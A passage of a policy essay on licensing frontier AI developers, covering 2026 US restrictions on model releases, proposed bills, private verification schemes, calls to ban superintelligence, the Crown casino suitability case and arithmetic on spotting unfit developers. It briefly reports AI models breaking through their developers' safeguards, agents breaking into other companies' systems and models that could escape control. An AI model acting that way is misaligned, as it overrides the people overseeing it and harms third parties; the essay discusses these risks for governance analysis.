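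According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said on 7 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI released the model two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. By then, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, but the government had not explained how it chose them.

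### The government's reasons

The security concerns were serious. A model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws can help people repair them, but it can also help attackers exploit them. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials hoped to keep such capabilities from criminals and hostile states by limiting access. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-5.6 could find the components of an attack on a web browser but couldn't assemble a complete one unaided. But the company acknowledged that such tests can't anticipate every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

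There is also a reasonable argument for acting quickly. An official who is told that people can bypass the safeguards on a widely used model may not be able to wait for a hearing, and some of the evidence may have to stay secret.

Urgency can justify only a short period without reasons or review. The Commerce Department could have suspended Fable on a Friday and given Anthropic a written explanation the next week. But Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence, and it regained permission through private talks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Urgency also doesn't explain why the government kept the whole framework secret in August, after two months of preparation.

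### Three critics who call it licensing

Ball had advised the Trump administration on AI and was about to join OpenAI when he wrote his June essay, so he had ties to both sides. He called the executive order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He agreed with the administration that the dangers were real, but complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials in charge. He predicted that these officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard.

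The feared standstill was brief. Within about two weeks of his essay, both Fable and GPT-5.6 were available to the public. But there was still no published standard, so a company couldn't tell from these approvals what it would have to do next time.

The libertarian Cato Institute opposes government approval of AI models in any form. Yet Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, thinks the White House's current "licensing system in disguise" might be worse than a formal one. If Congress created a regulator, it would at least define the regulator's powers, and the regulator would have to publish its reasoning and let companies and scientists challenge it. Anthropic had no such procedure and had to negotiate with the White House.

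From the left, Adam Conner reaches much the same conclusion in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let presidents restrict dangerous models temporarily. But he worries about a president who can do so in secret. In his hypothetical examples, such a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

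The critics' agreement carries more weight because they want such different policies. Londoño would keep government review to a minimum, Conner would write it into law, and Ball would have private auditors examine the developers. It would be hard to dismiss all three as opponents of regulation or of Trump.

It is harder to establish whether officials actually favoured anyone. Anthropic, which was fighting the Defense Department in court, received a compulsory order, while OpenAI, which had signed a contract to supply the department's classified systems, received a request. The difference looks suspicious, but timing could explain it. Anthropic had already released Fable, so restricting it meant withdrawing it, whereas OpenAI could still change its plans. The delays were also fairly similar, at 19 days for Fable and 13 for the wider release of GPT-5.6. Published criteria would have allowed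 outsiders to check whether the two companies met the same standard.

RUSI argues that Fable's sudden withdrawal gives other countries more reason to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones that anyone can download. If they do, American restrictions will have moved customers, and perhaps later developers, beyond the reach of an American licensor. RUSI presents this as likely but has no count of how many have moved.

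### How far published rules would help

Supporters of licensing can reply that all this happened without a licensing law. The government used existing export controls, without public criteria, reasons that companies could answer or an independent appeals body. A proper statute would provide all three. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

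De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, describes what such a process would need. The government would publish the capabilities that trigger a review and set a maximum length for it. If the review exceeded that limit, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its grounds. Every decision would come with written reasons and a right of appeal to a different authority. The government would also publish annual figures on how many models it had reviewed and the results.

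Officials could do most of this without revealing secrets. De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades publicly stated which encryption strengths and processor speeds they cover, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The EU's AI Office is another precedent, since it can demand access to a general-purpose model but, as RUSI notes, only under published articles of the AI Act.

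This reply answers the complaints about secrecy and arbitrary treatment well, but it is weaker against Wheeler's objection. The FCC had a statute, published rules and court oversight, and he still concluded that spectrum licences had come to serve the companies that held them. Having to give reasons makes it harder for an official to punish an enemy, but an industry can still help write a test that suits it and defend the result through proper procedure.

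The reply also assumes that the government would know what to publish. According to Ball, the administration didn't yet know which safeguards would satisfy it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) raise a related problem in *An FDA for AI?*, arguing that AI models are difficult to approve as regulators approve drugs because the product is hard to define and some of the risks are so poorly understood that nobody can put a probability on them. If Congress told a licensor to judge whether a developer was "safe" but couldn't define the word, officials would have nearly as much discretion as before.

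A licensing law would also leave in place the powers that officials used in 2026. A president who disliked a licensor's decision to approve a company could still impose export controls on its models or call it a supply chain risk. Conner wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to any restriction on an AI model, whatever authority the government relies on. Without a provision like that, a company might have to satisfy the licensor and then negotiate with the White House.

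American courts might also limit licensing. Byrd suspected that licensing software would violate the First Amendment, because courts have treated software as speech, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that free-speech protection would not rule out model licensing. It also finds that due process requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the developer has a right to a fair procedure only if it has such an interest.

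The episode is also an imperfect guide to an organisation licence, because it concerned the release of particular models. The order against Anthropic also affected internal use, since foreign employees lost access to Fable and Mythos, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lost the right to train, and both could keep selling their older models. Nobody examined their owners or managers for fitness, so we can't learn from it whether such an examination would find the right companies unfit. It does show how officials behaved when they had wide discretion over a valuable product and little duty to explain themselves.

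An organisation licence would give them a larger threat. A judgement about a company's honesty is harder to check than a score on a cybersecurity test, so it is easier to manipulate. Every developer, and any politician who wanted something from it, would also know when its licence was next due for renewal. A right of appeal would help only if it worked quickly. If each training run took 116 days, as assumed earlier, a company's competitors could each train three models in the year it took to overturn a refusal.

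## The case for rules on conduct, or a prohibition, instead of choosing who may train

Some people who think frontier AI is dangerous enough to regulate still don't want a government to choose who may train it. One group would let any company train it, hold every large developer to the same duties and license the outsiders who check on them. The other would ban everyone from building the most dangerous systems, because they believe no organisation is fit to do so. Members of Congress have introduced bills for both approaches, but Congress has passed neither.

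### Licensing the checkers

Dean Ball, who called the White House's approvals a licensing regime, has worked out the first position in some detail. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. A certified developer would have met a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would protect it from liability when customers misused its models.

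Ball doubted that any government could control all AI development. He estimated that the cost of a given capability falls about tenfold within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $140 million to train today could be matched for $1.4 million in two years, and far more organisations could afford to do so than a licensor could examine. He aimed instead for "a modicum of order" among the few firms at the frontier.

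In his June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball called these bodies independent verification organisations, a name used by Fathom, an organisation with which he is affiliated. They would check whether a developer followed its own safety plan and how it governed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Ball wants them to be private because they could pay more than a government agency, buy computing power quickly and experiment with new methods, such as continuous audits run partly by AI. Foreign governments might also trust them more than an arm of the US government. A federal agency or council would license these organisations, much as states license accountants. FINRA, a private body under government oversight, already regulates American stockbrokers.

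In the voluntary version of this plan, a developer that lost its certificate could lawfully go on training, but it could lose its legal protection from lawsuits, and the government could refuse to buy its models. Ball also expects that no company in a regulated industry would use an uncertified developer's models, and that insurers would be reluctant to cover the developer. A developer that sells mainly to banks and hospitals might lose most of its business even if no official ordered it to stop training.

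These penalties mostly work through customers, so they would do little to a developer that kept its best model to itself. It could use the model to build a successor, and its investors could fund the work. A power-seeking developer is the most likely to behave this way.

Ball's checkers would also begin by judging each developer against rules that the developer wrote. He accepts this criticism, but thinks that after a few years inside these companies the checkers could help to write a common standard. Until then, they might audit the wrong document. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own. He concludes that a developer will submit one thing for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

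Competition between checkers is another problem, because developers may prefer a lenient one. In a hypothetical market with seven developers and three checkers, each checker would have two or three clients, and losing one could cut its income by a third or a half. Ball's 2025 plan includes safeguards against checkers lowering their standards to win clients. But the government would still have to notice when a checker had become lenient, which is much like noticing when a developer has become careless.

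### The bills and company plans of 2026

Ball said that by late June OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all expressed support for the broad idea of independent verification, though he was sure none would endorse every word of his plan. OpenAI published a policy blueprint that month, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body.

The White House has so far settled for promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. A company that broke its promise would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but the accord sets no penalty.

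Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. The bill would write independent verification into law. An under secretary would license the verifiers (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). Fathom supports the bill because it would hold developers and verifiers to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved poor. These provisions partly answer the complaint that developers would be judging themselves by their own rules.

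Three senators have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would give developers a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic has also shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts describes the draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

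On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than his company's draft. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The evaluators would work inside a developer with access like an employee's. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that he compared them to bank supervisors.

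The table below compares these plans with Ball's. Its entries on the FRONTIER Act are based on summaries by the bill trackers BillTrack50 and PolicyRisk, and those on Amodei's essay are based mainly on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Plan | Who is covered | Who checks | How often | Who can stop what | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | The largest developers | Private bodies licensed by the government | Possibly continuously | Checkers can withdraw a certificate; training stops only if the law makes certificates compulsory | Failure to follow the developer's own safety plan, at first |
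| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; outside checks only for the very largest, with revenue above $5 billion | Licensed independent verification organisations | Ongoing assessment, with annual audits | The Commerce Secretary can suspend development or deployment | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers of the most advanced models | In dispute | Not published | The government can block a release; the company can go to court | A judgement that the model is unsafe |
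| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, under the framework behind the bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Regularly | A federal judge can halt release or use, at the department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes |
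| Amodei's essay | Companies at or near the frontier | A government agency or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | Before training, internal use and release, with evaluators present in between | An authority can stop training, internal use or release | Unacceptable risk to society, or failure to meet the safety standard for the model's capability |

The differences in proof matter most. The three causes in Anthropic's draft are a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model that escapes its developer's control. The Hugging Face break-in arguably involved two of them, but Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused widespread deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The draft concerns future risk, so the Commerce Department could act before a disaster. But it would have to persuade a judge that one was foreseeable and near, and a break-in at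 one company might not be enough evidence.

The draft would also stop any other federal agency from suspending a model. If it had been law in June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to put his evidence before a judge instead of taking Fable offline with a letter. The same requirement would make it much harder for the government to act on a danger it only partly understood.

A month later Amodei also asked for a power to halt training and for a lower standard of proof. He wants stricter state laws to stay in force in most areas, and he doesn't think obeying an AI law should protect a company from lawsuits. Without that protection, Ball's 2025 plan would lose its main reward for certified developers, because they would remain liable.

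Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. Common Dreams (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had supported "exactly one federal bill", its own draft, which contained few of Amodei's ideas. Anthropic has taken some costly steps voluntarily. It postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it has begun testing a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next one. But Anthropic can end these measures at any time. Bullock has suggested a better test, which is to have somebody write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic's lobbyists support it.

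### What has happened to the bills

House leaders referred the FRONTIER Act to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science when it was introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and possibly a December floor vote on a combined package.

Trahan has since begun rewriting it. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The outline she released on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published a full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement,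 and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and two of the three, John Thune and Ted Cruz, are Republicans, whose party loses control of the Senate in January. Anthropic's proposal was still an early, private draft when Baker Botts described it in November. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

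### When a power to suspend training becomes a licence

Licensing and suspension orders can both make it unlawful for a named company to train. A licensing law requires a developer to get approval before training, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it train until the Commerce Secretary orders it to stop, which the Secretary can do only with evidence of imminent catastrophic risk.

The force of such an order depends partly on the size of the penalties. According to Trahan's office, ordinary violations of the FRONTIER Act would cost up to $1 million each per day. One violation lasting through an assumed 116-day training run could cost up to $116 million, not far below the assumed $140 million cost of the run. That is 2.3% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. PolicyRisk puts the civil penalty for defying an emergency order at up to $10 million, a small sum for such a company,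 but adds that violators could also face criminal charges. Managers would probably worry more about prosecution than about the fine.

Amodei's principles come closer to a licence. Suppose a developer with poor security planned to train a model powerful enough to require strong protection against theft. Under his plan, it would have to assess the risks before training, and the authority could then block the run because the company's security didn't meet the standard for a model of that capability. The same defences would protect all the company's models, so it could train nothing at that level until it had fixed them, which for that company would have the same effect as a suspended licence.

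If training could not begin until the authority had given its decision, the plan would amount to model approval. If the authority could intervene but did not have to, the plan's effect would depend largely on whether it had enough staff to read the assessments in time. For example, an authority that received a 300-page assessment on Friday and had no power to delay a run on Monday would in effect approve almost everything.

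Ball's plan can also become a licensing scheme. He mentions that governments could require the largest developers to hold certificates "in order to participate in the AI field". An uncertified company would then be shut out, and the private bodies that issue certificates would become licensors. A president might find it harder to pressure several private bodies than one agency. But developers could choose which body certifies them, whereas casino owners can't choose their gaming commission.

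Even so, all these plans omit parts of the full licensing proposal. None sets an expiry date on a developer's permission, as Jayapal's charters would. None includes a test of whether a developer's owners are honest, or a hearing at which members of the public can object. A developer refused a licence because its owners had lied to inspectors might need new owners, whereas one suspended for poor security can start again once it has fixed the problem.

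### Forbidding superintelligence to everyone

The second position starts from the view that nobody knows how to control an AI system far more capable than people. If that is right, an honest, well-managed company is no fitter to build one than a dishonest company, and a fitness test would not make building it any safer.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, after models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken through their developers' safeguards. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The bill has not passed and, like the others, will lapse in January.

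Casar replied to Amodei's essay with "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, while Amodei would only ease off the accelerator. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. That leaves the decision with a company that has investors, rivals and a large payroll, and Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would know when to stop. Supporters of a prohibition want companies to be stopped by someone who wouldn't gain from letting them continue.

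In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues that governments shouldn't wait for another "warning shot" before they prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI's proposal combines a prohibition with licences for less powerful systems, so a person can support both. In Britain, campaigners are backing a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel.

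Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, criticise case-by-case approval. They argue that scientists and regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so official checks could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

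This argument also creates a problem for a prohibition, because if nobody can tell in advance how dangerous a model will be, they also can't tell whether it will surpass human abilities. A ban would have to use a proxy such as computing power, which would have the same weakness as in a licensing law. The ban would also need much the same monitoring of chips and data centres.

A developer could also go as close to the limit as the rules allow. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, raises this objection to Amodei's proposed speed limit, under which a model much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve the next generation. Assuming each model takes 116 days to train and its successor has to wait for its help, a 90-day delay would cut the pace from about three generations a year to just under two. A developer whose models were each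 twice as useful as the last would still advance quickly. During the wait, it could also train the next model without that help.

The other large objection concerns China. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project takes this risk seriously but draws a different conclusion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as the United States could go without losing. He expects making the risk from AI very small to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would last.

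That plan is more cautious than a permanent national ban, and more realistic about work moving abroad. If one country banned superintelligence on its own, it would stop its own developers, but their engineers and investors could leave for a country without a ban. A strict licensing law could have the same effect, though it would at least let some developers stay.

### What licensing advocates can answer

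Supporters of common duties object that a licensor must predict which developers will behave badly, whereas an auditor only has to find out which ones already have. They also fear that a licensing office could decide which companies succeed. Officials have less room to reward friends if every large developer has the same duties and is judged only on its conduct.

An advocate of licensing can reply that the law still has to deal with a developer that keeps breaking its duties. Such a developer may be able to afford the fines, and losing a certificate may not hurt it if it needs few customers. Amodei's comparison with aviation and medicine supports this reply, because he argues that even if most companies operate safely, one that breaks the rules can endanger the public. Anyone who would let the government halt that company's training already accepts that some developers may be excluded. The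 remaining dispute is whether the government should first have to prove that a company is dangerous, or the company should first have to prove that it is fit to train.

Rules on conduct suit ordinary faults such as weak security, because ordering a company to fix the fault is quicker and fairer than ruling on its character. The case for licensing is stronger when the people in charge are at fault, because managers who conceal one test result can conceal the next, and a new rule won't make them honest. It is hard to say how often a licensor would need to rule on a company's character, with only five to ten developers to watch.

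Those who want a prohibition object that a licence would make reckless work respectable, because a developer could answer any critic by pointing to it. Advocates of licensing can reply that a ban on superintelligence would not cover today's frontier models once any pause had ended, and that these models already break into other companies' systems. Someone would still have to monitor developers working just below the ban's threshold.

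Supporters of licensing have to concede that a fitness test for developers can't make an uncontrollable system safe. If no developer could prove each system safe, as Bengio demands, his licensor would have to refuse them all, and keep refusing while every applicant insisted that a rival abroad was about to build such a system first.

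## Can a review tell an unfit developer from a fit one?

A fitness test might still keep careless or dishonest companies away from systems that a better company could control, but only if the licensor can recognise those companies before they cause serious harm. Bank and casino regulators have tried to identify unfit companies for decades, and in 2018 one regulator passed a company that three later inquiries found unfit.

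### Owners, managers, record and candour

In Britain, nobody may take a senior post at a bank until the regulators have judged that person honest, competent and financially sound. The bank has to collect references covering the previous six years. Anyone buying 10% or more of the bank needs approval too, since a dishonest owner could hire respectable managers and then overrule them. The bank must also deal openly with its regulators and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know.

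The regulators examine a company's owners, senior managers, record and candour. Candour matters most because the company holds most of the evidence about the other three.

Casino regulators ask similar questions but worry more about organised crime. In the Australian state of Victoria, a casino operator must have a good reputation for "character, honesty and integrity" and be financially sound. The regulator also judges the operator's associates, the people and companies with influence over the operator.

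An AI licensor could borrow most of this. It could ask who can overrule the chief executive, whether the head of security has ever stopped a training run, which safety commitments the company has broken, and how soon the company told the authorities about its last serious incident.

### How Crown passed its review in 2018

Crown Melbourne, a subsidiary of Crown Resorts, holds Victoria's only casino licence, which runs until 2050, according to VGCCC's *Sixth Casino Review*. The regulator must investigate at least every five years whether the company is still suitable to hold it. This review is a weaker check than the licence renewal in the full AI proposal, because the casino licence continues unless the regulator acts.

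The *Sixth Review of the Casino Operator and Licence* (2018), by the Victorian Commission for Gambling and Liquor Regulation (VCGLR), then the regulator, found that Crown had sound finances, experienced directors and a satisfactory corporate structure. It reported nothing that reflected badly on Crown's honesty or integrity. It criticised the company's governance and described three disciplinary actions, one for altering 17 gaming machines without approval. It made 20 recommendations and concluded that Crown remained suitable.

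The review left out the most serious event of the period. In October 2016 Chinese police arrested 19 Crown employees for promoting gambling to Chinese residents, and 16 of them went to prison. The VCGLR explained that its investigation of the arrests was incomplete, partly because Crown was still handing over documents.

But its investigators had already concluded, in a draft of the VCGLR's *Sixth Casino Review* dated 8 June 2018, that the detentions were "foreseeable and avoidable". A week later the VCGLR sent Crown a revised draft that took account of a letter from the company and a meeting with its chief legal officer, Joshua Preston. Crown replied on 19 June with a letter, *Sixth Review of the Casino Operator and Licence*, proposing specific changes to the wording.

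Regulators often let companies correct drafts about themselves, and these letters don't prove that Crown's objections got the China finding removed. But the published review did not indicate what the investigators thought. That same month, Crown's board discussed asking the regulator to send the minister a short summary instead of its full China report, and seeking an injunction if the regulator refused.

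### Exposure, unsuitability and return

On 28 July 2019 the television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Jenny Jiang, one of the employees who had gone to prison. She alleged that Crown had told staff to keep promoting the business during a Chinese crackdown, and not to cooperate with the authorities if detained. The VCGLR had been about to finish its China investigation but now had to continue it.

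Patricia Bergin, a former judge, led an inquiry for New South Wales, where Crown planned to run a casino in Sydney. Her *Inquiry under section 143 of the Casino Control Act 1992* (2021) examined money laundering, the China arrests and Crown's dealings with junket operators, which bring wealthy gamblers to casinos for a commission. Bergin found that criminals had laundered millions of dollars through a Crown subsidiary's bank account, and that Crown had worked with junket operators linked to organised crime.

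Victoria then appointed its own inquiry, led by Ray Finkelstein, a former federal judge. The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence (2021) called Crown Melbourne's conduct "illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative". The company had claimed tax deductions that its own lawyers thought doubtful or wrong, and had hidden their nature from the regulator. It had helped Chinese customers get around China's currency controls to move up to A$160 million. It had bullied the regulator and given it false information, and its staff had often failed to help people whose gambling was ruining them. Finkelstein wrote that the only finding open to him was that Crown Melbourne was unsuitable.

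He still advised against cancelling the licence at once. Closure could have harmed the state's economy and people who had done nothing wrong, and Crown had brought in a new board and begun an expensive programme of reform. He recommended putting the company under a special manager for two years. The manager could attend board meetings, read every record and order the directors to do or not do something. The licence would then end unless the regulator was "clearly satisfied" that Crown had become suitable.

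The state government accepted all 33 recommendations, according to SBS. A third inquiry, in Western Australia, also found Crown unsuitable without taking away its licence (The Drop's *Crown unsuitable to hold Perth casino gaming licence*). In March 2024 Victoria's new gambling regulator, the VGCCC, declared itself "clearly satisfied" with Crown, as Capital Brief's *Crown to retain Melbourne casino licence* reported. Outsiders will have to wait to see whether it was right, and the next full review is planned to start in mid-2027, nine years after the last one, according to the VGCCC's *Periodic investigations into the casino operator*.

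### What the inquiries had that the review lacked

The VCGLR could already demand documents and question executives, and a court could punish anyone who refused, so a lack of power is an unlikely explanation. According to the Royal Commission's *Crown Melbourne and the regulator*, the VCGLR's investigators began in September 2017 with emailed requests that set no deadline, and didn't send formal notices until January 2018.

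Crown also misled the regulator. In August 2017 Preston gave it a presentation that relied on advice from a risk consultancy. The consultancy had warned that Chinese police were monitoring people who worked in the gambling business, but Crown told the regulator that the police were monitoring people "engaged in gambling", which sounds like the customers.

In March 2018 an investigator showed Jason O'Connor, the executive in charge of overseas high rollers, a February 2015 news article about a Chinese crackdown on foreign casinos. O'Connor said he had not been aware of any crackdown aimed at casinos. But a colleague had emailed him the same article the day after it appeared, and he had replied that staff needed to take extra care. O'Connor later blamed his poor memory on illness and the trauma of his own detention in China. Finkelstein accepted that these may have affected him, but pointed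 out that neither O'Connor nor the two lawyers in the room had corrected the answer.

The inquiries had evidence from sources that Crown didn't control. Shareholders had sued over the effect of the arrests on Crown's share price, and the lawsuit forced the company to restore and search old backup tapes. Many documents reached the regulator through that search, and Finkelstein presumed that it would never have seen them without the lawsuit. Jiang's interview was also independent evidence, from an employee with first-hand knowledge and little reason to protect the company.

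The inquiries also had stronger powers. The VCGLR couldn't make witnesses answer on oath. By 17 May 2021, Finkelstein's royal commission had heard nine people in private, all on oath or affirmation. IMGL (2025), an association of gambling lawyers, says that Crown also withheld "reams of vital material" from the regulator by using legal privilege, which protects a client's communications with its lawyers. Bergin could demand privileged documents, but only after a court case with another casino company, Melco, that lasted into June 2020 (Cate Faehrmann's *Casino Control Amendment (Inquiries) Bill 2020*).

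The inquiries could concentrate on suspected misconduct as well. The 2018 review had to cover everything from alcohol service to workers' compensation.

Better evidence might still not have been enough. By May 2019 the VCGLR had collected enough to conclude, in another draft, that Crown never used its risk management system to deal with the warnings from China, yet it still considered the company suitable. The regulator's approach, as described in the 2018 review, "requires there to be trust in the casino operator". That is a poor way to find out whether a company is honest, though it may be a sensible way to supervise one already known to be. Neither the 2013 review nor the 2018 one exposed Crown's tax plan, which dated from 2011.

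In the Royal Commission's *The powers of the regulator*, Finkelstein proposed remedies that an AI licensor could copy. The company would have a legal duty to make full and frank disclosure, its executives would answer on oath, and it would pay for experts the regulator approved. An AI licensor could also compare a developer's account with records held by others, such as its cloud provider's logs of how much computing it used.

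Crown is only one case, and it attracted three inquiries because the review had failed. A regulator that forces out a bad operator early doesn't prompt a royal commission, so we can't infer from Crown how often reviews fail. The case does show that a company can pass an experienced regulator's examination by controlling what the regulator sees, and a frontier developer would have at least as much control over the evidence.

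### The arithmetic of ten applicants

Suppose that ten developers apply for licences and two of them are unfit. The review catches 70% of unfit applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of fit ones. (All the figures in this example are assumed.)

On average, the licensor will refuse 1.4 of the two unfit developers and 0.8 of the eight fit ones. That makes 2.2 refusals, more than a third of them mistaken. If its errors are independent, it has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of refusing both unfit developers, and so a 51% chance of licensing at least one. The chance that it judges all ten correctly is only about 21%.

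A stricter review that caught 90% of unfit applicants but wrongly refused 30% of fit ones would reduce the chance of licensing an unfit developer to 19%. It would also refuse 2.4 fit developers on average, and more than half of its refusals would be mistaken. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one unfit developer could do. If it could cause a catastrophe, refusing two fit companies might be justified, even though they would object.

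The two unfit developers' chances of getting a licence may not be independent either. If both hid their faults in the same way, perhaps with the same consultants, the licensor might catch both or miss both. With the original review, the chance of licensing at least one unfit developer would then fall from 51% to 30%, but the licensor would license both whenever it missed one.

The licensor would also struggle to learn how good its review was. Suppose one review catches 70% of unfit developers and another catches only 40%. If two unfit developers apply, the better review catches exactly one of them 42% of the time, and the worse review does so 48% of the time. A licensor that later found it had caught one and missed the other would learn almost nothing about which kind of review it had.

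More cases would only slowly make it clearer how well the licensor spots unfit applicants. If it had judged ten over a decade and caught seven, the true share it catches could plausibly be between about 35% and 93% (the 95% confidence interval). A bank that lends to thousands of people can test and adjust its credit scoring far more precisely.

Checking whether a review identifies unfit developers requires finding out later which applicants were unfit. A developer that fails the review can't train frontier models, so nobody sees whether it would have done so safely. If a licensed developer avoids disaster, it may have been careful or lucky.

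### What the incidents of 2026 reveal

During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed incidents involving their AI agents. A fitness test therefore can't distinguish between these four developers by whether they have had an incident.

Suppose a fifth of developers are unfit, and in a given year 90% of unfit developers and 80% of fit ones have an agent incident and disclose it. A disclosure then raises the probability that a developer is unfit from 20% to just 22%.

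Now suppose that unfit developers hide half of their incidents. Only 45% of them would disclose one, compared with 80% of fit developers. A disclosure would then lower the probability of unfitness to about 12%, while a clean record would raise it to 41%. A licensor that judged developers by the number of incidents they disclosed would therefore favour unfit ones.

Comparing the number of incidents has similar problems. A company that runs a million agents will probably have more incidents than one that runs a thousand, and a company that searches its logs carefully will find more of its incidents. A licensor could adjust for the number of agents if developers reported it, but would find it harder to measure how carefully they search their logs.

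How a company handled an incident is more informative. The licensor could ask how long the agent had been active before anyone noticed, whether managers had ignored a warning, and whether the fault returned after managers said it was fixed. It could also compare the company's public account with the logs. The Hugging Face break-in is a good candidate for such an inquiry.

A licensor would also want to know why disclosure to Australia came late. Staff may have needed time to work out what had happened, nobody may have thought to tell a foreign government, or managers may have known and decided to wait. A deliberate delay would count seriously against the managers' candour, but the licensor couldn't tell from the date alone which explanation is right.

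A licensor that counts disclosures against developers will also receive fewer of them. Suppose that reporting an incident raises a developer's chance of losing its licence by 20 percentage points. If the developer stays silent, there is a 10% chance that somebody finds out, and the licensor then refuses renewal in 60% of cases. Silence therefore raises the chance by only 6 points, so a cynical manager would not report the incident.

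Harsher punishment for concealment can't solve this alone. Even if the licensor refused every developer it caught hiding an incident, hiding one would raise a developer's risk of refusal by only 10 points. The licensor would also have to reduce the penalty for honest reporting below 10 points, or make concealment easier to discover by protecting employees who speak up and inspecting logs without notice. If the chance of discovery were 40% and the refusal rate stayed at the original 60%, hiding an incident would add 24 points, and reporting would become the safer choice.

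The licensor couldn't promise to ignore everything a developer reported, because some incidents show that managers are unfit. It could count reporting in the company's favour and judge the reported conduct separately. Developers would have to see the licensor do this several times before they believed it would, and because there are so few developers, that could take years.

### Scoring what companies promise

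Developers' published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks, seem to offer a fairer comparison because every company can answer the same questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

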